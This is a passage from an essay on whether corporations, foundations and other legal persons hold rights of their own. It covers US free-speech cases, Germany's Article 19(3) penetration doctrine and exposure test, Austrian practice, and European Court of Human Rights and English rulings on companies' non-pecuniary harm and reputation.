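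Wright, following Kant, holds that free speech belongs to an innate right to freedom and that nobody can transfer it. You can sell your car, by contrast, because you acquired your right to it. You can authorise a lawyer to speak for you in court, but you cannot hand over your power to speak altogether, because the lawyer could use it only while you consented. An association can therefore express only opinions that its members have agreed to express as the opinions of the group.

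Wright explains such agreements using the work of the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. In the simplest case, members openly express their readiness to hold a view as a body, and each knows that the others have done so. This is too demanding for large organisations, so Wright adopts an amendment by the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, under which certain members, such as a board of directors, may settle the group's view if the others have tacitly accepted their authority to do so. For example, if the board of the American Civil Liberties Union supports a racist group's right to march, it is natural to say that the organisation does too, even if few of its members agree.

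Wright denies that shareholders have given a business company's directors any such authority. The company exists to increase the value of each shareholder's investment, and people buy and sell its shares to suit their own finances. Shareholders are like gym members, who use the same machines but each want to improve their own fitness. If the gym announced that everyone should exercise for twenty minutes three times a week, people would take this as the management's opinion, or at most suppose that the members happened to agree. Shareholders are no more committed to the company's opinions than gym members are to the gym's opinions on exercise.

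The argument is persuasive when a company takes a position on abortion or endorses a senator. It is less persuasive when the speech serves a purpose the shareholders share. Suppose a city plans a special tax on gyms, and a company that owns one pays for advertisements against it. The shareholders have hired managers to protect their investment, much as a client hires a lawyer, and arguing against the tax seems to be part of that job. Wright would perhaps allow the company only a right to restate its purpose blandly, which is surprisingly strict. A supporter of Wright could reply that the shareholders have authorised a use of their money but have expressed no opinion, since one of them could vote for the tax the next day without contradicting herself. If so, any right the company has to run the advertisements comes from the shareholders' property and not from their freedom of speech. This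 is close to what the Massachusetts court held before the Supreme Court reversed it.

Five relatives who own a firm can discuss and agree on what it stands for, so they could easily satisfy even Gilbert's stricter condition. Wright accepts that *Hobby Lobby* may challenge the traditional picture of a business company, and treats whether investors bought their shares mainly to make a profit as a factual question. The argument therefore weakens the case for expression rights much more for companies like Coca-Cola than for family businesses. It does not affect the listener-based rationale, which does not rely on the members' opinions.

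### What this implies for an entity with no members

On the derivative view, an entity that has no members and represents no other identifiable people has no constitutional rights of its own. Without people who have associated for a relevant purpose, Blair and Pollman write, there is "simply no source for a derivative right". Such an entity could still have instrumental rights, but only where somebody outside it would benefit. Protecting its property from the government could help its creditors, who might otherwise go unpaid. Protection against searches would make sense if its employees kept private papers in its offices. It is hard to see whose faith a right to religious freedom would protect. Its speech would be easiest to defend, because *Bellotti* separates the value of speech from the identity of the speaker.

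*Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) complicates the prediction. The New Hampshire legislature had changed the college's charter and transferred its property to a new board. The old trustees sued, and the court held that the charter was a contract the state could not alter on its own. The college had no shareholders, and its donors no longer had any direct interest in the money they had given, but the judges reasoned that the corporation "stands in their place" and would distribute the money as they would have done. Blair and Pollman count this as a derivative right, which it is if the people behind an entity can include its past donors. That is easy enough to accept while the donors are alive, but once they are dead, the derivative view faces the same difficulty as with the lighthouse foundation.

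One could also derive an entity's rights from its purpose. Justice Rehnquist moved in this direction in his *Bellotti* dissent, arguing that a business corporation should have the rights "incidental" to its existence. A state that creates a company with the power to hold property implicitly promises not to take that property without due process of law, but a company can trade without a right to campaign. Donaldson (2019) develops a moral version of the idea in *Androids and Corporations*, comparing a corporation to a robot that directs traffic in New York. The robot might have something like a right not to be hit by cars, because it could not do its work otherwise. It would have no right to vote, even if it could walk to a polling station. Donaldson rejects religious and political rights for business companies on the same ground.

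An entity can keep its purpose after losing all its members, so it can have rights under this approach even when it would have none under the derivative view. But the rule that protects the robot from cars exists for the drivers and pedestrians who depend on it, and so far there is no reason to think the rule also exists for the robot.

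## Article 19(3) of the German Basic Law and the people behind the legal person

Unlike the US Constitution, Germany's Basic Law of 1949 expressly mentions juristic persons. Article 19(3) provides that the fundamental rights "also apply to domestic juristic persons" to the extent that they are "by their nature applicable" to them. According to Becker (2019), in *Grundrechtsberechtigung juristischer Personen (Art. 19 Abs. 3 GG)*, the earlier Weimar constitution had no such clause, and neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a general one.

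Article 19(3) does not state why an organisation should have fundamental rights. Its drafters considered listing the rights that organisations could claim and limiting the clause to bodies with legal personality, but they did neither and left hardly any record of why. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has therefore had to find a justification itself. It has relied on two, which usually lead to the same result for ordinary companies but can lead to different results for organisations with no people behind them.

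### The three questions

An organisation that thinks a German statute or judgment violates its fundamental rights can bring a constitutional complaint. The judges then have to settle three points under Article 19(3).

1. Is there a juristic person? The judges answer this generously. The regional branch of a political party once complained that an election law treated it unequally. It had no general legal capacity, but the law gave parties certain rights of their own, and the judges thought that this was enough. An organisation therefore needs only the capacity to hold the rights at stake.
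2. Is it domestic? The judges look for the place from which people actually run the organisation, and the nationality of its shareholders makes no difference. An international law firm, organised as a partnership under American law, complained about a search of its Munich office, where about thirty lawyers worked. The complaint failed, largely because the worldwide partnership had brought it.
3. Can this particular right apply to it? The organisation must be doing something that the right protects, as a newspaper publisher does when it invokes press freedom. The right must also not exist solely to protect features that only human beings have.

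Even foreign companies and state bodies can claim some procedural rights in Germany, because anyone who goes to court there has a right to a hearing and to the judge whom the law assigns to the case. When a French company complained, the Constitutional Court explained this by the importance of the right to a hearing for the rule of law. A trial in which the judge hears only one side is defective even if the other side is a tax office. This is close to what we would expect on the formal-device view, since the reason for the right lies in the procedure and implies nothing about the holder.

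### Looking through to human beings

The usual wording of the penetration doctrine comes from BVerfGE 21, 362, in which the Bundesverfassungsgericht (1967) rejected a regional pension insurer's complaint that the civil courts had refused its claim for reimbursement. The judges started from the dignity and freedom of the individual human being. They held that a juristic person can share in the fundamental rights only if its formation and activity express the free development of natural persons, especially if a *Durchgriff*, a reaching through to the people behind it, makes this seem sensible or necessary. The pension insurer did not qualify because it belonged to the state administration and carried out a public task.

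The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, explains the court's approach with the idea that a juristic person has a "personal substratum", meaning the people behind it. This turns the derivative view into a constitutional test. The roof-tile company passes easily because three people set it up and earn their living through it. Rauber (2019) observes in *Zur Grundrechtsberechtigung fremdstaatlich beherrschter juristischer Personen* that companies under private law rarely have trouble with the test.

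Rauber distinguishes a strict and a looser reading of the doctrine. On the strict reading, the organisation's own formation and activity must express the freedom of the people behind it. On the looser reading, it is enough that the organisation generally helps people to exercise their rights. The court needs the looser reading for churches, universities and public broadcasters, which can invoke the freedoms of religion, scholarship and broadcasting even though many of them are public bodies. Churches fit the doctrine well, because believers practise their faith through them. The constitutional lawyers Lenz and Gerhold object in *Die Grundrechtsberechtigung juristischer Personen* that the doctrine can hardly explain the rights of public broadcasters, which have no members. One could answer that listeners and viewers benefit, but then the people who matter are the audience, as in the *Bellotti*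 case, and the broadcaster does not express their freedom the way a choir expresses its singers'.

For most public bodies, the court asks what they were doing when the law affected them. It reached different results in two complaints from craft guilds, all of them voluntary, self-governing associations with the status of public bodies. The dental technicians' guilds negotiated payment agreements with the public health insurers, so the judges treated them as performing a public task and refused them fundamental rights. The orthopaedic technicians' guild had no such role, and the judges let it complain because it was representing its members' interests.

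The municipality of Sasbach tested the limits of this approach by claiming the fundamental right to property in a dispute over a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl. The court rejected the complaint on 8 July 1982 (Badura, *Eigentumsschutz der drittbetroffenen Gemeinde im atomrechtlichen Genehmigungsverfahren*). The judges called it a mistake to assume that public bodies acting outside their public tasks are as vulnerable as private owners. A town that owns a field near a nuclear plant has privileges that a neighbouring farmer lacks, and even its commercial activities must ultimately serve the common good. The judges also repeated the penetration formula, but their argument about vulnerability concerns the town's position and hardly mentions its residents.

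The Bavarian constitutional court disagrees. Under Bavaria's constitution, it lets public bodies claim the right to property when they use what they own for economic purposes. Becker prefers this approach because, when a state authority interferes with a town's land, the town is in much the same position as any other owner.

### The exposed position

Some scholars would examine only the organisation's situation, not the people behind it. They ask whether it is in a *grundrechtstypische Gefährdungslage*, meaning that it is exposed to the kind of danger that fundamental rights typically protect against. In English, this could be called the "exposure test".

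Rauber points out that the phrase adds little to the constitution's own reference to the "nature" of the rights until someone specifies the danger. Most supporters take the danger to be legal subjection, meaning that the organisation must obey the state as a citizen does. The tile company passes this test because officials can take its factory without its consent. The lighthouse foundation passes for the same reason, although it has no owners.

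The exposure test does not establish the own-interest view. Whatever is in danger must have something to lose, but a company can lose a purely legal position, such as its title to a factory, whether or not the loss is bad for it. A formalist can therefore also use the test as a sensible guide for assigning constitutional rights.

The court has never chosen between the two tests. It has often described the link to human freedom as a necessary condition, but has relied on exposure when that link gave no clear result, particularly for public bodies. Lenz and Gerhold compare the resulting case law to the Laocoön group, the ancient sculpture of a father and his sons entangled with snakes.

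### From property to privacy

Property and the freedom to pursue an occupation satisfy both tests. When the government seizes the tile factory or forbids the company to make tiles, the three shareholders lose income and the company is exposed to state power. Even the inviolability of the home extends to companies, because the court holds that this right covers business premises.

If the government compensates only the shareholders, the penetration doctrine offers little reason to protect the company, but the exposure test still favours protecting it. German procedure also treats the company's complaint as its own, since a juristic person cannot assert its members' fundamental rights or acquire them by transfer. German law differs here from *Hobby Lobby*, in which a company won an exemption based on a family's faith.

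A company cannot claim human dignity, bodily freedom, conscience, or the protection of marriage and family life. These exclusions are hard to explain under the penetration doctrine. The Smith sisters have dignity, consciences and perhaps families, so a judge who looked through Smith and Co to the sisters would find all these rights. Becker notes that there would then be no point in sorting rights into those only human beings can have and those companies can have too. He concludes that judges deciding whether a particular right applies must look at the juristic person's own activity. The court did so in a 2007 decision about bank data. It excluded rights tied to characteristics, forms of expression or relationships that belong only to natural persons, and called juristic persons mere creations of the legal order, made for a purpose.

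A defender of the derivative view can reply, as Blair and Pollman did about the American refusals, that the sisters keep their own dignity, so a right for the company would add nothing. This reply saves the derivative view by changing the question from who is behind the company to what those people would lose if the company had no right.

The harder cases concern the general right of personality, which German courts derived from the free development of the personality in Article 2(1) and human dignity in Article 1(1). It covers a person's name, image, spoken words and data, among other things. Some commentators would deny it to juristic persons altogether. The court distinguishes the parts of the right that exist for the sake of dignity from the rest.

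In BVerfGE 95, 220, a case about duties to keep recordings, the German Federal Constitutional Court refused companies the protection against self-incrimination. Someone who must choose between confessing and breaking the law faces an inner conflict, and the court regarded sparing people this conflict as chiefly a matter of dignity. The people who run a company do not face a comparable conflict when the evidence incriminates only the company. A company that has to hand over its records may well be fined because of them, so the German result cannot rest on companies facing no risk. The right protects against the inner conflict, which only somebody with a conscience, or at least a capacity for shame and fear, can face. US courts also refuse companies the privilege.

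Companies fared better in BVerfGE 106, 28, which concerned devices that let a third person listen in on telephone calls. The court held that a company can have a right to its own spoken word, and it derived the right from Article 2(1) alone, without relying on human dignity. Becker explains that the right protects not only the development of a personality but also control over one's own conduct and over what others may attribute to one. If a buyer for Smith and Co names her highest price in a call she believes is private, the company has something at stake when a hidden listener passes the price on. The buyer has a right to her own words too, but she may not care about the price once she has changed jobs. Becker likewise treats a company's name as a means of identifying it in business dealings, not as an expression of self-knowledge.

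The bank case, BVerfGE 118, 168, shows how much weaker such a right can be for a company. A statute required banks to record account numbers and account holders' names and to let public authorities retrieve them under certain conditions. A bank invoked the right to informational self-determination, which gives people control over the disclosure and use of their data. The court held that juristic persons can have this right but need less protection than human beings. A company can invoke it only when the state's handling of information endangers the specific freedom the company exercises, which for a business means its economic activity. The bank did not meet this condition, because the authorities learned about its dealings only through enquiries about its customers, and those enquiries did not necessarily lead to further investigation.

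A human being can object to an official reading her file even if she suffers no practical disadvantage, because her sense of being watched counts. A company, by contrast, must show that the information could affect the company's activities. This distinction suits an entity that has activities and aims but no inner life. It does not establish that the company has interests of its own, because interference with a company's business usually also costs its shareholders money.

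### Foundations

German law counts foundations, which have assets and a purpose but no members, among the juristic persons in Article 19(3), and the Constitutional Court has confirmed that they can hold fundamental rights. Rauber cites BVerfGE 46, 73 and BVerfGE 70, 138, and remarks that a personal substratum, meaning people behind the legal person, will be hard to find in such cases.

The looser reading of the penetration doctrine can cover some foundations. The earlier decision concerned a foundation that ran a Catholic hospital, and Catholics arguably practise charity through it. The lighthouse foundation is more difficult, because no living person exercises a fundamental right through it. If judges may count everyone who is pleased that an organisation exists, hardly any organisation will fail the test.

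The court's early case law supports the critics. Becker quotes a 1950s decision saying that Article 19(3) extends fundamental rights "even" to juristic persons, although these are not necessarily associations of natural persons. That sentence is hard to reconcile with the later claim that only a link to the free development of natural persons can justify the extension. Becker argues that foundations show that the people behind a legal person cannot be the general explanation for its rights. He adds that even an organisation with members differs from the sum of its members, because people act differently together than alone.

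A supporter of the derivative view could argue that human interests justify the general rule protecting foundations, even if no living person stands behind a particular one. People can leave their money to a cause only if they can trust that the state will not take it from the foundation once they are dead. A rule that protects every foundation therefore serves the freedom of everyone who might want to set one up. This is a good reason for foundations to have property rights, and it does not assume that they have interests of their own. But a judge who follows it no longer looks for people behind the particular foundation, so little remains of the penetration doctrine as a test.

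In Becker's view, Article 19(3) should provide protection where people need an additional right-holder, but should not shift rights away from human beings who can defend themselves. He gives the example of an insured man who objected to a law that diverted part of unemployment insurance contributions to the federal budget. The Constitutional Court allowed the man to bring the complaint himself, although he lost, and Becker infers that insurers do not need fundamental rights in such cases. By the same reasoning, the lighthouse foundation has an unusually strong claim, because if it cannot complain about the seizure of the lighthouse, perhaps nobody can. The lack of people behind the foundation is a difficulty under the penetration doctrine, but here it becomes a reason to give the foundation rights, provided that its purpose deserves protection.

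### Companies that belong to a state

Foundations have no owners, and a state-owned company has an owner that is not a human being. German courts normally deny state-owned companies fundamental rights under what lawyers call the confusion argument. The argument is that the state must respect fundamental rights, so it cannot also claim them against itself, even when it acts through a company.

Mixed ownership makes the argument harder to apply. In 1989 the court refused fundamental rights to an electricity company because the city of Hamburg, which held about 72 per cent of the shares, could decisively influence its management. The private investors who held the rest could no longer rely on the company to assert such rights. In the later *Fraport* decision, on the operator of Frankfurt airport, the court held that a company controlled by public shareholders must itself respect fundamental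 rights and cannot claim them.

The court was more generous to Deutsche Telekom, the telephone company, even though 31.7 per cent of its capital was attributable to the federal government. Lenz and Gerhold regard this as inconsistent, because a stake of that size gave the government an effective majority at shareholders' meetings. They would make a company's rights depend on who founded it. A company founded by private people should keep its rights until it no longer expresses their freedom at all, while one founded by the state should ordinarily gain rights only when the state has sold all its shares. This approach takes account of the people behind a company, but two otherwise identical companies could then have different rights because of their history.

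Becker would give ownership much less weight. He would presume that an organisation engaged in business has fundamental rights. He would presume that one performing a public task does not, unless it uses no public powers and the activity is merely a means to the task. It would then not matter whether a private firm, a town or a state-controlled company runs a power station.

The most difficult case involved a company owned by a foreign state. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany's parliament set fixed closing dates for the country's nuclear power stations. The German subsidiary of the energy company Vattenfall objected that the law violated its property rights. The Swedish state owned the subsidiary through a chain of other companies. The confusion argument did not apply, because Sweden has no duty to respect the fundamental rights in the German constitution and no special powers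 over people in Germany. Still, the judges would not decide the point on the German constitution alone. They also relied on the EU's freedom of establishment, which allows companies from one member state to set up in another, and held that Vattenfall could complain as an exception. According to Rauber, they gave weight to the law's direct effect and to their view that no other court could hear a challenge to it.

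Vattenfall largely won this part of its case. A 2002 law had limited how much more electricity each nuclear station could generate and had promised operators that they could use their full allocations. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016) found that the new closing dates would prevent Vattenfall from generating about 46,000 gigawatt-hours of its allocation in its own plants. That was roughly 30 per cent of its 2002 allocation and more than four years' output for a typical plant. Two competitors, E.ON and EnBW, could use their full allocations. The judges held that the burden was unreasonable, mainly because operators could legitimately expect the promise to last and because the new dates put Vattenfall and another company, RWE, at a disadvantage to their rivals without good reason.

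It is hard to see whose personal freedom the ruling protected. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, which has no fundamental rights in Germany when it acts in its own name. One could look past the state to the Swedish public, but Swedish taxpayers do not exercise their personal freedom when Vattenfall runs a reactor near Hamburg. The judges themselves wrote that property in nuclear plants "does not primarily serve the personal freedom of the individual". They still protected it, for reasons to do with promises and equal treatment that would apply to any operator. Becker suspects that the judges wanted to hear the case because the interference was so serious, and thinks they would have done better to discuss whether the German subsidiary could itself hold rights.

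### Italian furniture and the word "domestic"

EU law had already changed the second question in the test. A company held a licence to make furniture to designs by the architect Le Corbusier. A cigar manufacturer furnished a lounge in an exhibition hall with imitations, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice found no breach of copyright because the lounge let people use the furniture without transferring ownership. The company brought a constitutional complaint based on its right to property, although its headquarters were in Italy.

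The judges admitted that the Italian company was not "domestic" but still extended the fundamental rights to it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Decision regarding the protection of the fundamental rights of legal entities* (2011) explains that they did so because the EU treaties forbid discrimination on grounds of nationality and oblige member states to give each other's companies equal legal protection. To qualify, a company must have an adequate connection with Germany, which it will usually have if it operates there and can sue and be sued in the ordinary courts. The Italian company met this test but lost its case, since the civil judges could reasonably conclude that an EU directive left them no room to protect it further.

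Neither test explains this distinction between companies. An American chair manufacturer would be just as exposed to a German copyright ruling as an Italian manufacturer, and it would also have people behind it. The distinction rests on agreements between states, which fits the formal-device view better than either of its rivals.

### Austria

Austrian judges have managed without a general clause like Article 19(3). Austria's oldest catalogue of enforceable fundamental rights dates from 1867, and organisations began to invoke it almost at once. Silaghi (2026) reports in *Notes on the Austrian Discourse on Moral Persons as Addressees* that the second complaint in the published decisions of the old imperial court came from the Jewish religious community of Kalush. Nobody appeared for the community at the hearing, so the judges treated the complaint as withdrawn.

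The Austrian Constitutional Court examines each provision separately. It usually assumes that a company can complain and goes straight to whether the authorities broke the law. It tends to discuss the company's status only when it wants to exclude the company, and may then describe a right as strictly personal or as limited to human beings "by its nature". This resembles the third German question without the penetration doctrine. Judges compare the wording of the right with the features of a company, and need no theory of who stands behind it.

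The Austrian constitution's guarantee of equality before the law rules out privileges of birth, sex, status, class and religious confession. The court reasoned that a company has none of these characteristics and so cannot complain of unequal treatment based on them. It still allowed for complaints on other grounds, and its later decisions relaxed the restriction in practice.

Under this method, much can also depend on a single word. One Austrian provision guarantees freedom of religion to "everyone". In an early case brought by a municipality, the court held that the word covers all inhabitants regardless of citizenship, but only human beings. Silaghi notes that *Hobby Lobby* has received almost no attention in Austria. A shop chain there that sought a religious exemption would first have to deal with that ruling, though it could also try the European Convention on Human Rights, which is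 part of Austrian constitutional law.

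## Whether a company without feelings can suffer non-pecuniary harm

The European Convention on Human Rights allows individuals and "non-governmental organisations", which include business companies, to bring complaints against states. If the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg finds a violation, it can order the state to pay the victim. The payment may cover both financial loss and non-pecuniary harm, meaning harm that is not a loss of money or property. For a human victim, non-pecuniary harm usually means pain, fear, humiliation or distress. Companies have also claimed and received payments for non-pecuniary harm.

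Awards to companies for non-pecuniary harm test the own-interest view more directly than constitutional rights do. A court can give a company a right for the sake of its shareholders, or of the voters who hear its advertisements, without deciding whether a breach would harm the company. But compensation is supposed to make up for a harm, so judges have to identify the harm, and we can ask who suffered it. If all non-pecuniary harm is harm to feelings, an award to a company must be for somebody else's harm or for financial losses that nobody could calculate. If some harm remains after we exclude the managers' worries and the hidden financial losses, the company apparently had an interest of its own. A formalist can accept either answer, because the law may order payments for reasons unrelated to harm.

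### Seventeen years in the Lisbon courts

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Comingersoll S.A. v. Portugal* (2000). Comingersoll, a Portuguese equipment dealer, held eight bills of exchange (written undertakings to pay) from another company, worth 6.8 million escudos, or about €34,000. The other company did not pay, and in October 1982 Comingersoll asked a Lisbon court to enforce the debt. The debtor contested the claim and also litigated over legal aid and costs, and a third company raised an objection. A judge took four years and eight months just to set out which facts were still in dispute. By April 2000, about seventeen and a half years after Comingersoll had sued, the Lisbon court had still not finished. The Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge panel that hears the Strasbourg court's especially important cases, held unanimously that Portugal had violated the right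 to a hearing within a reasonable time.

Comingersoll claimed 20 million escudos for the debt at its current value. The judges refused because the outcome of the Lisbon case was still unknown. The company also claimed 5 million for non-pecuniary harm, arguing that the right to a timely hearing is universal and that there was no reason to distinguish juristic persons from natural ones. The Portuguese government replied that such awards compensate for anxiety, uncertainty and the mental stress of waiting. It argued that only human beings have these feelings, so a juristic person could never qualify.

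The judges rejected the objection, but most of their reasons concerned legal practice rather than the nature of companies. In 1994 the court had accepted that an association of Austrian soldiers might have suffered non-pecuniary harm. In 1999 it had compensated a banned Turkish political party, ÖZDEP, for the frustration of its members and founders. Under an older procedure, a committee of government representatives had awarded companies compensation for slow trials, and Portugal had not challenged the committee's power to do so in two Portuguese cases. Courts in several European countries had not ruled out such awards either. The judges also argued that money is the main remedy they can order, so they must be able to award it to companies if the right to a timely hearing is to be effective. This is a reason to make states pay even if the delay did the company no harm.

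The judges then said the harm to a company may include damage to its reputation, uncertainty in planning decisions, disruption in its management and, "albeit to a lesser degree", the anxiety and inconvenience of the management team. They awarded Comingersoll 1.5 million escudos, about €7,500.

Judge Rozakis, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the award but objected to counting the managers' anxiety towards it. The majority had taken this factor from the ÖZDEP case, which Rozakis thought a poor comparison because a political party is a looser organisation than a company and the right at stake there, freedom of association, belonged to the people who had formed the party. Rozakis described a company as "an independent living organism" that can suffer non-pecuniary harm because it has attributes of its own, such as a reputation, which a state can damage.

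The phrase resembles Gierke's language, but the argument doesn't depend on the biological comparison. It assumes that a company has a reputation separate from its managers', which is hard to deny, and that damage to that reputation is bad for the company in some non-financial way. The second assumption is the one in dispute, and Rozakis's opinion gives no argument for it.

### Whose harm was it?

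Anxiety is the easiest harm on the court's list to attribute, because the managers feel it. The judges also mentioned the "considerable inconvenience and prolonged uncertainty" of Comingersoll's directors and shareholders, none of whom had brought the case.

The Portuguese government used "uncertainty" to mean a feeling, the unpleasantness of not knowing how a case will end, while the judges used it to mean that a company can't settle its plans because it doesn't know how much money it will have. A company can certainly be uncertain in the judges' sense. But suppose the roof-tile company puts off buying a new kiln because a customer's debt is stuck in court. If it loses orders as a result, it has lost profits, which is pecuniary harm. If it would never have bought a kiln anyway, it is hard to see what harm the uncertainty did, except to people who worried about it.

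Disruption of management looks even more like a financial loss. When directors are meeting with lawyers, the company is paying for time they don't spend running the business. The judges said there is "no precise method" of calculating the consequences of such disruption, but a loss can be financial even if nobody can put a figure on it. The court accepts that pecuniary and non-pecuniary damage can be difficult to tell apart, and in such cases it sometimes awards a single sum for both.

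Damage to reputation is the best candidate for a non-pecuniary harm to the company itself. A firm can keep its good name for a century while all its staff and shareholders change. But a good name is useful to a business mainly because it brings in customers, credit and recruits. To test whether it matters to the company in any other way, suppose the tile company has filled its last order and is about to close when a newspaper falsely accuses it of having sold tiles with asbestos in them. The company loses no sales. The three shareholders may be furious, and their own reputations may suffer. I doubt that many people would count the company as a further victim, though a supporter of the own-interest view could say that it deserved to close with a clean record.

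Most of the harm on the court's list therefore either falls on the managers or is a financial loss to the company. Comingersoll's case supports this, since the judges emphasised that the delay had kept the company from recovering a fixed debt, which is a clearly financial loss.

### A castle and a construction company

The Strasbourg court has kept to its approach since 2000 without making it much clearer. *Blurring the line between natural and legal persons in a company's compensation* (Ward, 2024) discusses the case of SCI Le Château du Francport, a French property company that bought and renovated a castle. In 2002 an investigating judge had the castle seized on suspicion that the money came from crime. Squatters, looters and vandals damaged it while the state held it, and the French courts refused the company compensation. In June 2024 the Strasbourg court awarded the company €2 million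 for the financial damage and €10,000 for non-pecuniary harm, half of what the company had claimed for such harm.

The company had said that it was thrown into deep distress (*vif désarroi*). The judges avoided that phrase and reasoned that the legal process must have caused significant inconvenience to the company and its administrators, whom they expressly called natural persons, at least in running the company's affairs and in its commercial reputation. Ward finds this puzzling because the judges had just repeated that a company can qualify without being human, yet they relied on human beings to explain why this one did. The inconvenience to the administrators was part of the reason for making the award, not just a factor in its size. Ward notes that the court has gone further elsewhere and attributed "feelings of helplessness and frustration" to a company.

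The judges are stricter about who may bring a case. In *Anttila v. Finland*, a man was a shareholder in a publishing company, chairman of its board and editor of its magazine. When the authorities restricted what the magazine could print, he could not bring a case because the measure affected only the interests of companies. It is odd that a chairman's distress can increase his company's compensation but does not allow him to bring a case himself.

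*Theo National Construct S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in April 2026, concerned a construction company that had lost its half share in another firm through arbitrary court decisions. The company claimed more than €4.3 million for financial losses and received nothing, because it had not documented the value of its share and had claimed for things that the violation did not cause. It also asked for €35,000 for non-pecuniary harm, citing its managers' distress and the effect on its plans in Romania, where it had needed some of the lost equipment. The judges awarded €6,000 "in view of the circumstances of the case" and gave almost no other reasons. They may have accepted the distress, the effect on the company's plans or both, or they may have thought it unfair to award a wronged company only its legal costs.

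### What the awards show in bulk

*Measuring Violations of Human Rights*, by Altwicker-Hàmori, Altwicker and Peters, uses regression to identify factors associated with higher awards for non-pecuniary harm in the court's 2006 judgments. The sample covers 929 victims in 543 cases, with a median award of €3,000. Juristic persons received about 42 per cent more than human beings, after allowing for the kind of right violated and the state responsible. That figure comes directly from a logarithmic scale, and the exact conversion gives about 52 per cent.

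The result seems to point the opposite way from the Portuguese government's objection, but fewer than 2 per cent of the victims, about eighteen, were juristic persons. With so few, the usual margin of error runs from almost no difference to more than double. The study also groups companies with other organisations, including the Moscow branch of the Salvation Army. It leaves out every case in which the judges rejected the claim for non-pecuniary harm, so it can't show whether companies' claims are rejected more often than people's.

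Altwicker-Hàmori and colleagues attribute the gap to the people behind the organisation, much as the German penetration doctrine would. They reason that a company can't feel anxious, but it typically comprises several people who can. If judges were adding up those people's distress, we would expect much larger differences. Two people who suffer the same violation and complain together will often receive an award each, so an extra 52 per cent would cover only about half of one additional person's award. The researchers did not record how many people each organisation had, which would have let them test their explanation. A slow trial may also disrupt a business more than a household, in which case the premium reflects financial loss.

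### Reputation in the pocket

English judges have usually been blunter about companies. In a 1963 libel case, Lord Reid said that a company has no feelings to injure and "can only be injured in its pocket". Yet a company could sue for libel without proving that it had lost money, under a rule dating from a colliery company's case in the 1890s.

In *Jameel v. Wall Street Journal Europe* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reconsidered the rule that a trading company can sue for libel without proving financial loss. The newspaper had reported in 2002 that the Saudi central bank, at the request of the United States, was monitoring the accounts of prominent Saudi businesses, including the group run by Mohammed Jameel, in case money from them reached terrorists. A jury awarded Jameel £30,000 and his trading company £10,000, although the company had not proved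 any financial loss. The newspaper won in the House of Lords because the article was responsible journalism on a matter of public interest, but the judges upheld the rule for companies by three votes to two.

Lord Bingham, in the majority, thought that a good name is valuable to a company, as it is to a person. A libel can make people less willing to deal with a firm and less proud to work for it. Lost pride is a different harm from lost sales, but the staff feel it, not the company. He added that damages should be modest when a company has lost no money. Lord Hoffmann dissented, arguing that a person's reputation is part of his personality, whereas a commercial company "has no soul" and its reputation is merely a commercial asset. Baroness Hale, also dissenting, was more concerned about critics of large corporations, who need the freedom to speak as much as critics of governments do.

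Parliament later moved towards the dissenters. Under the Defamation Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales, nobody can sue over a statement unless it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. For a body that trades for profit, harm counts as serious only if it has caused or is likely to cause "serious financial loss". The Act therefore treats a business's reputation as a financial asset, at least in deciding who may sue. The reason could be Lord Hoffmann's, that a company has nothing else to lose, or Baroness Hale's, that the public needs to be able to criticise companies. Only Lord Hoffmann's reason counts against the own-interest view, since someone can think that a company has interests of its own and still want to protect its critics from being sued.

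The European Court of Human Rights also gives a company's reputation less weight when it conflicts with somebody's freedom of speech. *Freitas Rangel v. Portugal* (2022) concerned a journalist who had told a parliamentary committee that the professional associations of judges and prosecutors were leaking confidential files to the press. The Portuguese courts convicted him of insulting a legal entity but disagreed about damages. The trial court ordered him to pay each association €50,000. The Lisbon Court of Appeal cut this to €10,000, reasoning that a legal entity's honour does not come from human dignity and that such an entity does not suffer as a human being does. The Supreme Court raised it to €25,000, partly because the associations had shown, through their executive bodies, that the remarks had profoundly affected them.

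The Strasbourg judges ruled that the penalties had violated the journalist's freedom of expression. They wrote that damage to an individual's reputation may affect his dignity, while the reputation of a legal entity is "devoid of that moral dimension". They called it debatable whether a legal entity has a right to reputation at all. In 2011 the court had drawn the same contrast for commercial reputation in *Uj v. Hungary*, where a journalist had crudely insulted the wine of a state-owned producer. This is compatible with *Comingersoll*, because an interest can deserve some compensation when a state violates it and still give way to a critic's right to speak. But it suggests that judges who put reputation first on their list of harms to a company mean something different by the word than they would for a person.

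Hilary Young argues in *Adding Insult to Injury in Corporate Defamation Damages* that companies, like people, have reputations worth protecting, but that courts should not increase a company's damages because the defendant acted with malice or refused to apologise. Such behaviour makes a libel more hurtful to a person, but it can't hurt a company in that way.

### Borrowed distress and its alternatives

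Judges could defend the Strasbourg approach by attributing distress to companies as they attribute knowledge. If a court can attribute a cashier's knowledge to Tesco, perhaps it can attribute a director's distress to Comingersoll. *A Company's Right to Damages for Non-Pecuniary Loss* (Wilcox, 2016) examines this idea in English and Strasbourg law and concludes that the rules on such damages should follow core legal principles, for the sake of coherence, certainty and justice.

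The company's separate legal personality is the principle most obviously at stake. In favour of attributing directors' distress to the company, Wilcox considers their central role and the duties they owe it. Against this, a company may have many directors, their responsibilities vary widely, and one company can be a director of another. These are serious difficulties. If one director can't sleep and the other four are calm, it is unclear whether the company is distressed. A corporate director has no feelings of its own, so judges would have to look for distress among its directors, and perhaps further up the chain.

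Attributing distress to a company also has a different effect from attributing knowledge to it. Attributing the cashier's knowledge to Tesco kept the law on video sales effective. Compensation is supposed to reach whoever suffered, but attributing managers' distress to Comingersoll gives the award to the company. A shareholder who never heard of the case may then benefit, while a manager who worried about it for ten years and then retired gets nothing. If his anxiety deserves compensation, he should receive it, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see why the company should receive any.

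The best reply to this criticism is that courts can still award companies non-pecuniary damages without basing them on anyone's anxiety. Judge Serghides made this argument in a separate opinion in the Moldovan case. He reasoned that a company has "neither consciousness nor feelings", so its non-pecuniary harm must be "objective and institutional", meaning damage to its reputation, credibility or organisational stability, or to its ability to conduct its affairs with some certainty. On his approach, judges would first explain why the company itself counts as a victim, and then consider only injuries that a legal person can suffer in its own right, not the distress of the people around it.

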